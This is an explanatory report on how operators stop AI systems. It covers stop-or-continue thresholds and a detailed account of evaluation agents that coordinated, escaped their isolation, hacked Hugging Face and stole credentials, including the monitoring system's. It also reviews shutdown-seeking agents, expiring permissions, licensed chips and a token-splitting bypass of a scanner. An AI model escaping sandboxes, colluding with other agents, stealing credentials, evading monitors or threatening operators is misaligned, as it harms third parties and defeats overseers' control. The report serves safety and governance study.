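Suppose a wrongful stop costs $200,000 and a justified one avoids a loss of $19.8 million. Stopping is then the less costly choice on average only if the chance of real danger is above 0.2 / 20, or 1%. In the invented example of a company whose agents complete a million runs a day, there was real danger after only 0.9% of single alarms, just below that threshold. Stopping would cost $198,200 on average, and carrying on would cost $178,200.

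The rule narrowly favours carrying on. It would favour stopping if L were $22.1 million instead of $19.8 million, and nobody can estimate such losses to within 10%. A result this close is a reason to look for a cheaper response than a full stop. Suppose cutting off the agent's network access costs $10,000 if the agent is harmless and prevents three-quarters of the loss if it is not. That measure is worth taking once the probability that the agent is harmful exceeds about 0.07%, so a single alarm easily justifies it.

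The operator can also investigate. The earlier example included a second check that confirmed 90% of real alarms and 2% of false ones. The table compares the average cost of carrying on, stopping at once, and stopping only if such a check confirms the alarm. In the last column, a quarter of the loss happens before the check finishes.

| Probability of danger | Carry on | Stop now | Check first, no delay | Check first, with delay |
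|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | $178,000 | $198,000 | $22,000 | $62,000 |
| 5% | $990,000 | $190,000 | $103,000 | $326,000 |
| 28.8% | $5,702,000 | $142,000 | $573,000 | $1,856,000 |

At 0.9%, checking is by far the best choice, even with the delay. At 5%, checking is best only if less than about a tenth of the loss would happen during the check. Otherwise, the operator does better to stop immediately. If the damage built up evenly over five hours, the check would have to take less than about half an hour.

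The last row shows the case where one check has confirmed the alarm. A second check of the same quality would do more harm than good, even if it took no time, because it would wrongly clear one dangerous run in ten, so the operator should stop the system and investigate afterwards.

A short pause can also remove the cost of waiting. If halting the agent during the check costs $5,000, pausing and checking after a single alarm costs about $27,000 on average, compared with $62,000 for checking while the agent runs. This works only for tasks that can resume where they left off.

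If a second monitor whose errors were independent of the first's also raised an alarm, the probability of danger would rise from 0.9% to about 89%. An operator who handles each alarm separately would miss this increase.

### Chances to stop the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test would score them. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, another independent research firm.

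OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes several earlier points at which staff could have intervened. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and also found cases of forbidden internet access. That team was not in a position to act on the problem, and nearly six weeks later the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered.

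On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about agents probing the internal research network for open services. On-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using an internal software store as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The alarm was genuine and staff roughly understood its cause, so the failure came at the second step, the decision. In terms of the stopping rule, they had no reason to think the probability of misbehaviour was low, and they probably underestimated the potential loss. OpenAI also had an incentive to continue, because it would have borne the cost of interrupting the test, while much of the eventual damage fell on Hugging Face. A company that counted only a tenth of the $19.8 million loss in the earlier example would raise its threshold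 for stopping from 1% to about 9%.

The agents used the software store so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and found that someone had taken administrator control of it. This time OpenAI took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and paused some evaluations. It rebuilt the store, blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents had reached the internet again by shortly after midnight UTC.

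Casar (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, objected in a letter to OpenAI that it let evaluations continue after both alarms. That is accurate for 27 June, but on 5 July OpenAI stopped some of them for about two days. The second failure came when OpenAI restarted them. It had repaired the software the agents exploited, but it ran agents with the same tendencies on the same test, where many tasks were impossible to solve as intended.

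The attack left very little time for a decision. Early on 11 July, the agents got a Hugging Face server to reveal some of its credentials, and that afternoon they ran their first command on a Hugging Face server. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling a single process to having administrator access across several groups of machines. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face.

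Two events ended the attack, and OpenAI did not deliberately cause either. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. METR could not establish why, but thinks some outside process probably killed them. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the rest. Some of the remaining agents noticed that their credentials no longer worked. One assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait, while another posted on the message board that its credential was dead.

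Losing access to Hugging Face did not shut the agents down. OpenAI's tests continued, and on 19 July agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. The last part of the sequence shows how long even a successful response can take:

- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces the intrusion. The next day OpenAI contacts it as a customer, to ask whether the attack has affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July, 12:03 UTC:** OpenAI's security tool raises an alarm about unusual activity in the research environment.
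- **14:43:** Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors.
- **17:37:** Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs.
- **20 July:** OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, contacts the company and connects the two incidents.
- **23 July:** OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work involving the family of research models mainly responsible. On 29 July it finds and shuts down one more version.

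More than five and a half hours passed between the alarm on 19 July and the first stop. During that time the agents gained access to credentials belonging to the monitoring system, so the delay could have weakened OpenAI's ability to see what they did next. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents a week after Hugging Face locked them out.

There is better evidence about what the agents did than about how people responded. METR's team read messages and transcripts for the period up to 13 July, but its agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's response, so only OpenAI has described who received which alarm and what they decided. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Casar asked for the logs, which would let outsiders check OpenAI's account, but OpenAI did not provide them.

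### The 30-minute rule

After the incident, OpenAI changed how staff respond when they are unsure whether an alarm is real. It aims for its monitors to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. Staff paged about a severe alarm may end the activity immediately, and OpenAI expects them to pause it unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The new rule requires the staff on call to have a reason to continue, whereas on 27 June they seem to have needed a reason to stop. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause the run in June whatever they thought of the likely damage, because the alarm was true and they could not have shown it to be false. For the alarm of 19 July, the rule would have required a pause by about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

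British railways used a similar default. When a train broke down, the guard walked back along the line and clipped small explosive charges to the rail to warn the next driver. Perez quotes the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, under which a driver who set off a charge had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If no further signal followed, he had to treat the silence as a danger signal.

The rule also implies a threshold. If "conclusively" means 99.9% sure that the alarm is false, staff have to stop whenever the probability of danger exceeds 0.1%. With a wrongful stop costing $200,000, that threshold is right if a justified stop avoids a loss of about $200 million. This may be reasonable for agents that can break into other companies, but it would be far too cautious for an agent that sorts invoices. OpenAI reserves the rule for severe alarms, so the rule's effect depends heavily on which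 alarms the company classes as severe. It is developing a list of triggers that includes attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, and staff had evidence of both in June.

Thirty minutes is also a short time for an investigation. Many of the transcripts that METR examined ran to millions of tokens, so its researchers had to have AI agents read most of the material. These AI reviewers made errors that the researchers did not catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent under review. In one case, a reviewer did not make clear that an agent's use of stolen credentials was plainly malicious. Responders who rely on a similar summary could dismiss a real alarm. A pause is the safer outcome when an investigation is rushed, but frequent unnecessary pauses would pressure staff to declare alarms false.

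OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may well be true, and a day would have been ample time to end an evaluation, but the alarm of 27 June had already given people two weeks' warning. Better monitoring would have prevented the attack only if combined with something like the 30-minute rule.

The incident therefore suggests that monitoring is not always the hardest step, although monitoring failed too. OpenAI had not yet extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to these tests, and nobody at the company detected the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

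### Human and automatic stops

People can fail to act even when the danger is obvious and the means of stopping it is beside them. In the escalator accident near Boston in February 2026, riders did not press the stop button, although doing so needed no permission or expertise and was unlikely to hurt anyone. Perez recounts that two of them tried to help by briefly pulling at the trapped man before moving on, but the first call for help came only after about twenty minutes. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator.

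The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. In July the same escalator trapped a second person, and someone stopped it within about two minutes. One case cannot show that the campaign was responsible, particularly since the first death had been widely reported, but it is consistent with the idea that people act faster when they have thought about the decision beforehand.

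An operator watching AI agents has a harder task than those riders because the danger is less visible, a mistaken stop does harm, and most alarms are false. Perez reviews research on human oversight, which finds that people tend to accept a machine's judgement when it is wrong and sometimes override it when it is right. Their attention also fades when they watch a process that rarely needs them. An operator who has cleared 500 false alarms may well clear the next alarm too quickly.

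Software can monitor continuously and act in seconds. OpenAI is building tools that halt evaluations across the company by type of work, agent or task, and is working on a system that ends an evaluation if the staff it pages do not respond within a short time. People still make the shutdown decision for now, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), the company wants monitoring with graded responses and, eventually, fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

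Ending a run when nobody answers an alarm protects against absent staff, but it would not have helped on 27 June, when staff answered, investigated and chose to continue. Only a fully automatic stop, or a shutdown rule that staff could not waive, would have removed that choice.

Automatic stopping is a poor response to weak evidence. In the company with a million runs a day, stopping after every first alarm would halt about 1,000 harmless runs, costing $200 million a day to avoid losses of $178 million. Waiting for the second check before stopping would halt only 20 harmless runs, costing $4 million to avoid losses of about $160 million. The case for automation is strong at that stage because human review would add delay and might wrongly clear some real alarms.

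An abrupt halt can also leave work in an unsafe state, as with the hospital records moved halfway to a new server. An attacker or another agent could set off false alarms to get a system shut down. Operators can reduce both risks by making the automatic response mild and easy to reverse, for example by suspending an agent's network access until someone has looked at the evidence.

Train alarms combine automatic stops with human judgment. On current British carriages, as Perez describes them, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, the train keeps moving and the driver decides whether to stop there or at the next platform, where passengers can get off safely. The designers made the stop automatic where stopping is almost always safe and left the decision to a trained driver in other places. An AI developer could likewise halt an isolated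 test automatically but require a person to approve the shutdown of an agent that runs a hospital's systems.

This arrangement needs people to respond visibly to alarms. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London, and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked as designed, but the doors stayed shut, and passengers saw no staff and little sign of a response. About thirteen of them climbed out from the ends of the carriages onto the track. Employees who report a misbehaving agent and hear nothing may likewise act on their own, or stop reporting.

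Automation also does not settle who may stop a system when no alarm has sounded. After a fire in 2012, California changed its oil refinery rules so that any employee may recommend a shutdown on safety grounds and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. The rule connects the person most likely to see a hazard with the person who has authority to act on it. OpenAI lacked that connection in May, when one team saw agents reach the internet but incident response leaders did not learn what this meant. The company now plans to specify who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve its return to service.

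Software that stops a system automatically still carries out a human decision, because someone set its threshold. Staff who dislike interruptions can set that threshold too high. But they have to set it in advance and in general terms, so a reviewer can examine their choice more easily than a judgement made by one tired person at night.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

The Hugging Face incident is unusually well documented, but it is only one case. Perez's study of the AI Incident Database looks for a broader pattern. He worked from a copy made in May 2026, which held 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003, and used 80 of them to develop his questions. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then separately answered those questions for each of the other 1,400. The questions were:

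- Was the AI system central to the harm, or only incidental to it?
- What stopped the system? The options were an automatic technical cut-off, a decision by a private company such as the developer, a cut-off by a platform or cloud provider, a court order, a government order, or nothing.
- If nothing stopped it, could something have done so, and was the missing element technical or legal?

The first question left the 1,213 incidents behind his finding that roughly 80%, or about 970, had no stop.

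Perez predicted that systems would go unstopped more often because the technology or legal authority to stop them was missing than because somebody failed to act, and the results supported this. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, authority was missing more often than technology overall, but technology was missing more often for physical harms and agentic systems. Stops were still more common for more autonomous systems.

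By this measure the Hugging Face incident was unusual. OpenAI had the authority and the technical means to end its own tests, and only the decision to do so was missing. The escalator accident was the same kind of failure. A law that requires developers to build a cut-off would address the more common problem in Perez's data but would not have changed what happened on 27 June.

How far these findings can be trusted depends partly on the two models. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, they gave the same answer on 91% of incidents for the first question, 80% for what stopped the system and 60% for whether a stop was feasible. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because two coders who both answer "nothing" most of the time will often match. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

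kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The three questions scored 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32. For the question about what stopped the system, a kappa of 0.46 implies that chance alone would have produced about 63% agreement, so the models achieved a little under half of the possible improvement over chance. Perez points out that kappa tends to understate agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they do here.

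The main result holds despite these disagreements. The models disagreed about whether anything stopped the system in about a fifth of the incidents. Even if something did stop it in all of those, the share with no stop would still be about 60%. The findings about what was missing are much less certain, because they depend on a question the models disagreed on in two cases out of five.

Agreement between the models also does not show that they were right, because both read the same reports. A reporter who describes a harmful chatbot may not mention that the company later withdrew it, and both models could then record that nothing stopped it. Perez fixed the questions before the coding began, reviewed the hard cases himself and registered his rules for resolving disagreements before applying them to the whole collection. But he had already seen the disagreements in a preview of 200 incidents,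 which influenced those rules.

The database also contains only publicly reported harms and near misses, so it probably leaves out many cases in which someone stopped a system before anything newsworthy happened. The 80% figure is therefore not an estimate of the chance that a dangerous system will go unstopped. Few of the incidents involved agents, and Perez's definition of an agent includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots, which differ greatly from a language model with access to a company's network.

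Failures to act are probably undercounted too. News reports seldom reveal that employees saw an alarm and decided to carry on, and the public knows about the decision of 27 June only because OpenAI disclosed it.

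## Mechanisms that stop a system without an alarm

If a monitor misses a danger, or staff carry on despite an alarm, the system keeps running. Some designs are meant to make stopping the default instead. Developers could build an agent whose goal is to be shut down, and which will stop itself once it becomes capable enough. They could also give a system temporary permission to run, so that it stops unless somebody renews the permission.

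### Agents that seek shutdown

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such an agent would be useless if it could shut itself down immediately, so its developers put an obstacle between it and its off switch. They remove the obstacle once the agent has done enough work. Until then, the agent can get past it only by using an ability the developers consider dangerous.

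Developers who worry about hacking could give an agent the goal of being shut down and lock its shutdown button in a digital safe. The agent would have to do its job to get access, but if it learned to hack into the safe, it would switch itself off.

Goldstein and Robinson claim three benefits:

- **The goal is easier to specify.** Nobody knows how to define human flourishing for a machine, but shutdown could mean that the agent's computing use falls below a set level. Developers could reward the agent in training for pressing a button, and the same goal would suit any task.
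- **The agent has less reason to take extreme precautions.** An agent told to make at least 1,000 paperclips can never be completely sure that it has succeeded, so it may go on making and counting them indefinitely. An agent that has shut down can't do anything more to make sure.
- **The goal acts as a tripwire.** Developers don't have to detect the dangerous ability, because the agent uses it to stop.

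Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge limits to the first two benefits. The agent might learn to value pressing the button instead of shutting down, and then disable the mechanism so that it could press the button and stay on. It might also try to disempower people before pressing the button, if it feared that it would get only one attempt. They reply that people might block this effort, so going straight for the button is more reliable. That is convincing when the button is within reach, but less so when the agent expects people to interfere anyway.

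### Conitzer's safety valve

Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, develops the idea into what he calls a shutdown safety valve. The agent's main goal is to shut down quickly and without disturbing anything else. If it can't do that, it tries to be helpful.

The agent works inside a deliberately weak sandbox, which is itself inside a second sandbox that is as strong as the developers can make it. The shutdown button is between the two. An agent with modest abilities can't get out of the inner sandbox, so it does useful work through a restricted channel, such as text messages. A more capable agent breaks out of the inner sandbox, finds the button and presses it, well before it could break out of the outer one.

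The inner sandbox needs an exit for each dangerous ability. One of Conitzer's exits is a public website that shuts the agent down after a single visit. An agent could use this exit immediately if it gained free access to the web or persuaded a person to visit the site. Another is a set of puzzles about what other people think. Solving them should be easier than manipulating a real person.

An agent may try to avoid an ordinary tripwire, but this agent wants to set the tripwire off, so it has no reason to hide its ability to do so.

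Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers would never create a dangerous system if four assumptions hold. An invented scale makes them easier to follow. Suppose an agent becomes dangerous at a capability of 80 and can leave the inner sandbox at 60. The developers build versions at 50, 65 and 85, in that order. The second version gets out and presses the button, so the developers never build the third. This requires that

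- every dangerous ability has an exit that is easier to use than the ability is to misuse,
- the developers test a version that falls in the gap, here between 60 and 80,
- that version presses the button at once, and
- the developers then stop building stronger versions.

He calls these assumptions rather strong. If the developers went straight from 50 to 85, the first agent able to reach the button would already be dangerous. It might still press the button, but only its goal would stop it from doing something else.

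The valve reduces the need to watch for new abilities while the agent is running, but the developers have to foresee those abilities when they build the exits. A monitor is also meant to catch harmful actions that require no new ability, such as paying a forged invoice, and these don't trigger the valve. If training or experience changed the agent's goals, using the exit might no longer be one of them. Goldstein and Robinson concede that their proposal doesn't address such changes, or an agent that only pretends to be safe during testing.

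### Provoking a shutdown

Soares and colleagues warned in 2015 that an agent that wants to be shut down may manipulate people into shutting it down. Suppose the agent values being shut down at 100 and staying on at 0. Doing its assigned work gives it a 60% chance of being shut down, and threatening its operators gives it a 95% chance. The agent would then prefer threats, because their expected value is 95, compared with 60 for doing the work.

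Goldstein and Robinson answer that developers can make misbehaviour less rewarding for the agent. One option is a "slow shutdown", which cuts the agent's computing power until it is almost off and can no longer manipulate anyone. If the agent values that state at 50, threats are worth 0.95 × 50 = 47.5, and work becomes the better choice. But people can respond this way only if they recognise the misbehaviour. An agent that made plausible mistakes until the company gave up on it would still get a full shutdown, so the operators do need a monitor.

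A reader of Goldstein and Robinson's earlier draft argued that when a shutdown-seeking agent is given a hard task, causing a disaster may be much easier than succeeding, and either would get it switched off. Another commenter suggested that people should give in to any plausible threat by shutting the agent down immediately, losing its work but learning how to build a better one. The first reader replied that the risk of shutdown discourages an ordinary AI system from making threats, but shutting down a shutdown-seeking system rewards it for making them.

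That reply identifies a real disadvantage of the design. Giving in quickly limits the harm from an agent that threatens first, but not from one that acts without warning. Goldstein and Robinson propose instead using shutdown-seeking agents only during development, to test the process safely, and then deploying agents with other goals. They acknowledge that the deployed agents would no longer have the tripwire.

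### Staying off, and other goals

An agent might also go too far to make sure that it stays off. Conitzer's examples include blowing up the world and creating other AI systems to check that the shutdown worked. He would make speed and minimal side effects part of the goal, and provide a button so simple that anything more elaborate would be a waste of effort. He also suggests defining the goal as pressing the button and thereby shutting down, because an agent whose only goal is to press the button may find a way to do so and stay on, and one whose only goal is to be off may choose a destructive method.

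It is also unclear what an agent would count as itself. Goldstein and Robinson mention the danger that an agent might identify with all its copies and try to destroy them all. A commenter on their draft asked what shutting "itself" down would mean for a system made of many separate calls to a model. It could mean ending one call, stopping the program that makes the calls, or deleting the model's weights everywhere, which would require attacking other people's computers.

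The agent might not pursue the specified goal. Conitzer points out that a language model's behaviour depends on its training and higher-level instructions as well as its prompt. If earlier instructions told it to complete every objective, it might postpone shutdown until it had finished its secondary task, possibly making major changes to the world on the way. He has no general solution, but says developers can combine the valve with other safeguards, including whatever makes the secondary goal safe. He adds that the valve may help even if developers miss some dangerous abilities, because another ability may trigger it first.

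Neither paper reports an experiment, so it remains open whether training can produce an agent that reliably wants to stop.

### What developers do after the valve trips

When the valve works, the company loses a product that was about to become more capable. The easiest response is to strengthen the inner sandbox and start again. In the invented example, raising the exit from 60 to 70 still leaves a margin before danger begins at 80. Raising it to 85 removes the warning, and the developers may not know that danger begins at 80.

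Goldstein and Robinson see the chance to try again as an advantage, since each failure is safe and helps the developers design a better obstacle. Conitzer thinks a restart may make sense once the developers have studied what happened and learned something that justifies it. He argues that if they only make the exit harder, the original safeguard was pointless. He also fears competition over who will accept the most risk. His concern seems well founded, given how quickly OpenAI restarted its ExploitGym tests in July 2026.

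Companies may also avoid the valve because an agent could spend all its time looking for a way to get shut down. Conitzer expects that developers can get the agent to give up soon. If shutdown is worth 100 to it and an hour of work is worth 1, an hour's search is worthwhile only if it has more than a 1% chance of success. That approach works only if shutdown has a limited value. If shutdown took absolute priority over work, even a tiny chance of success would justify searching forever.

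An agent that finds an exit late could also cause harm, because people might have depended on it for years by then. Conitzer therefore prefers exits that an agent finds either immediately or never.

### Permission that runs out

A dead man's switch stops a machine when its operator stops doing something. On some trains, the driver has to keep a pedal pressed, and the brakes come on if the driver collapses. A default-off AI system similarly stops unless someone renews its permission to run.

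A company can give an agent credentials that expire, for example every hour, unless a separate program or person renews them. The agent must not be able to renew them itself. An agent that everyone had forgotten about would lose its access once the renewals stopped, as would any copy that relied on them. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that, according to Axios, blocks the credentials behind a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, but somebody has to give the order.

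The length of the renewal interval limits how long a dangerous agent can run. Suppose a company checks its agent every T hours and renews its permission only if it passes. If the agent becomes dangerous at a random moment and the next check always catches it, it runs for at most T hours and for T/2 on average. If each check catches it with probability *r*, independently of the others, the average is longer:

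average dangerous running time = T × (1/r − 1/2)

If each check catches a dangerous agent half the time, the agent keeps running for 1.5 intervals on average. Shorter intervals reduce this time but give renewals more chances to fail by accident, such as through a network fault. The table assumes that the agent becomes dangerous once a year and then does $5,000 of damage an hour, that each check catches it half the time, and that one renewal in 1,000 fails by accident, costing $20,000 each time.

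| Renewal interval | Average dangerous running time | Damage per year | Accidental stops per year | Cost of accidental stops | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.5 hours | $7,500 | 8.8 | $175,200 | $182,700 |
| 6 hours | 9 hours | $45,000 | 1.5 | $29,200 | $74,200 |
| 1 day | 36 hours | $180,000 | 0.4 | $7,300 | $187,300 |
| 1 week | 252 hours | $1,260,000 | 0.05 | $1,000 | $1,261,000 |

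Six hours is the best of these intervals if damage builds up evenly, but it rarely does. Expiring permission limits only how long an agent runs, so it can't cap the harm done in that time. A fraudulent payment takes seconds, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face gained administrator access there in less than 13 hours.

The table also leaves out the staff time needed for the checks. Hourly checks of half an hour each would take 4,380 hours a year, more than two full-time jobs. A company could instead have software renew the permission whenever the agent responds, but a response would show only that the agent is running.

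Allowing for missed renewals weakens the time limit on an agent's permission to run. If the company renews permission every day but each renewal lasts three days, the agent can keep running through two failed renewals in a row. But an agent that fails its check on Tuesday can also keep running until Thursday, unless someone sends a separate order to stop.

### Chips that need a licence

The same idea can apply to hardware. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed adding a security module to data centre AI chips. The module would stop a chip from operating if it lacked up-to-date software or, where required, a current licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. CNAS mainly had export controls in mind, such as disabling smuggled chips, but a lapsed licence would stop whatever was running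 on the chip.

A chip that switches off by default is useful where an order to stop would never arrive. As Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out, nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. He proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip, each controlling some essential function. A block works as follows:

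1. It starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on.
2. It generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip's use.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with a secret key. A licence for one number won't work for another, so nobody can reuse an old one.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. The allowance falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops performing its function and the chip no longer works properly.

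An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the chip. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. The allowance limits the number of operations, so a chip running at half speed would take twice as long to use it up.

Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't immediately stop legitimate users. If someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would stop working permanently, so he recommends storing encrypted backups in several places. Anyone who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences.

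A lapsed licence need not switch a chip off completely. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) raises the possibility of always allowing a basic set of safe actions, which could help a hospital finish moving its records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND scheme that would cut a chip to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. Ten thousand such chips would still have the computing power of 100 normal ones, so the scheme is closer to a severe restriction than a stop.

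### What exists so far

CNAS estimated that leading companies could make the hardware secure enough in 18 months to four years. On the shortest estimate, a project started when the proposal appeared would have finished in mid-2025. In April 2026, Ansari still classified hardware off-switches as needing research and development, a category for mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

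*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forum post, is slightly more favourable. It reports that an early prototype of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, in which a separate processor supervises the AI chip, was successfully demonstrated in November 2024. But it adds that the technology was not ready for use and that no projects were active. Even if that prototype counts as working, neither account describes a licensed AI chip that an operator could rely on.

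Some parts are more advanced. Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence, which Ansari cites as a commercial precedent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a software update might add operating licences to existing AI chips, with new licences delivered on a physical drive if the chips are offline. This would be quicker to introduce than new hardware, but someone with physical access to the chips could defeat it more easily.

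Companies have made more progress with tracking chips. In November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas data centres to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies chips' identity and location and already covers more than 100,000 data centre processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location checks for advanced AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia privately told him it could meet them. Knowing where a chip is could help a regulator decide whether to renew its licence,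 but doesn't stop the chip.

Even if manufacturers added licences to every new chip, older chips would remain in use for years, and an agent with a copy of its model's weights could run on them.

### Deciding whether to renew

Petrie's paper does not address how to decide whether to grant authorisation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) makes licensing depend on a trusted authority that controls renewals. That authority has to judge whether the system is still safe, and needs the same evidence as an operator deciding whether to stop it. Under Petrie's basic design, it would also have to judge everything running on the chip at once, though he suggests later versions could license particular models.

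Default-off does help when the monitor isn't working. In the earlier example of a monitor that covered 80% of dangerous runs and caught 72% overall, renewing permission only for runs with a working monitor would also stop the 20% that weren't covered, bringing the total to 92%. Harmless runs without a working monitor would stop too. The remaining 8% of dangerous runs would continue because their monitor was working but didn't flag them.

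Such a rule would have stopped the unmonitored evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. It might not have changed the 27 June decision, because staff who see no need to stop a run would probably also renew its permission.

Renewal also gives the agent a reason to influence whoever grants it. To keep running, the agent could behave well just before each check, falsify the evidence or try to steal the signing key. Unannounced checks would make the first tactic harder, while guarding against the other two requires the protections that any monitor needs.

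Whoever controls renewals can also disable systems for reasons unrelated to safety. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement, because many governments would refuse to give another country that power. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes licences that any one of several governments could grant, and others that a majority or all of them would have to approve.

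The number of approvals required has a large effect on safety. Suppose each of five governments has a 70% chance of refusing to license a dangerous system and a 2% chance of refusing a harmless one, and they decide independently. If one approval is enough, a dangerous system loses its licence only when all five refuse, which happens 17% of the time. If a majority must approve, it loses its licence 84% of the time. If all five must approve, this rises to 99.8%, but a harmless system would also lose its licence about 10% of the time. If all five governments relied on the same flawed audit, requiring more approvals would add little protection.

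## Whether developers should share one solution

A licensing scheme for chips would stop every company's models in the same way. Most other shutdown mechanisms belong to a single developer and are built around its systems. People who want a more general solution may mean one that all developers use, or one that keeps working when an agent gets a new goal, becomes more capable or builds a successor.

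Whether developers share a solution is separate from whether it will work on future agents. A company could find a method that makes all its future agents accept shutdown, but keep it secret. Or every developer could adopt the same procedure for revoking credentials, and the next generation of agents might defeat it everywhere.

### Solutions that carry over

A developer can block the route an agent used to get around a restriction, but the agent may find another. When a scanner blocked its access token, OpenAI's long-running model got around the block by splitting the token in two. Even a small risk of this kind adds up across models. Suppose each new model has a 5% chance of defeating the existing shutdown mechanism without anyone noticing. Over ten models, the chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the developer retests the mechanism on every model, and the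 tests reveal four out of five such failures, the chance falls to about 10%. Retesting is a reasonable substitute for a solution that carries over to new models, provided the tests resemble the situations the model will meet.

It is a weaker substitute when AI systems build other AI systems. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recursive self-improvement as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor without human input. Nobody would have decided that the successor should accept shutdown, unless the earlier model had a reason to pass that trait on. Utility indifference gives the earlier model no such reason, and neutrality about when to stop doesn't guarantee one. The state's advisers want California to have the power to cap the development and use of such systems.

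Cut-offs outside the agent carry over well from one goal to another. Revoking credentials, for example, works the same way on an agent that pays invoices as on one that makes paperclips. It works less well on more capable agents, which may steal another credential. Designs that remove the agent's reason to resist shutdown are meant to cover that case, but the evidence for them comes from theory and small models. After reviewing roughly 130 sources, Perez concludes that engineers have made real progress on shutdown resistance but have no robust solution. Developers therefore have no finished solution of this kind to share, and a law requiring them all to adopt today's best design could delay a better one.

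### One developer's failure is everyone's risk

A system that its developer cannot stop may harm others. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran the tests that led to the July attack.

Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance per year of losing control of a dangerous system. The chance that at least one does is 9.6%. If four of the developers cut their own risk to 0.2%, that chance falls to 2.8%, and the fifth developer accounts for most of the remaining risk. If the fifth also cuts its risk to 0.2%, the chance falls to 1%.

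This supports a minimum level of safety for every developer whose systems could do such damage, but it does not require them all to reach it in the same way.

### What a developer loses by acting alone

A developer may not pay for a reliable shutdown mechanism if its rivals don't. In the invented figures below, two developers each start with 10. A developer that adopts the mechanism pays a safety tax of 2. If only one developer skips it, that developer also takes 2 in business from its rival. Each developer that skips it creates a risk of an accident, with an average cost of 3 to each developer and 20 to everyone else.

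| Developer A | Developer B | A's result | B's result | Average loss to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | Pays | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Pays | Skips | 3 | 9 | 20 |
| Skips | Pays | 9 | 3 | 20 |
| Skips | Skips | 4 | 4 | 40 |

If B pays, A gets 9 by skipping and 8 by paying. If B skips, A gets 4 by skipping and 3 by paying. A does better by skipping in both cases, and so does B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both skip and get 4 each, although they would have got 8 each if both had paid, and everyone else bears the largest loss.

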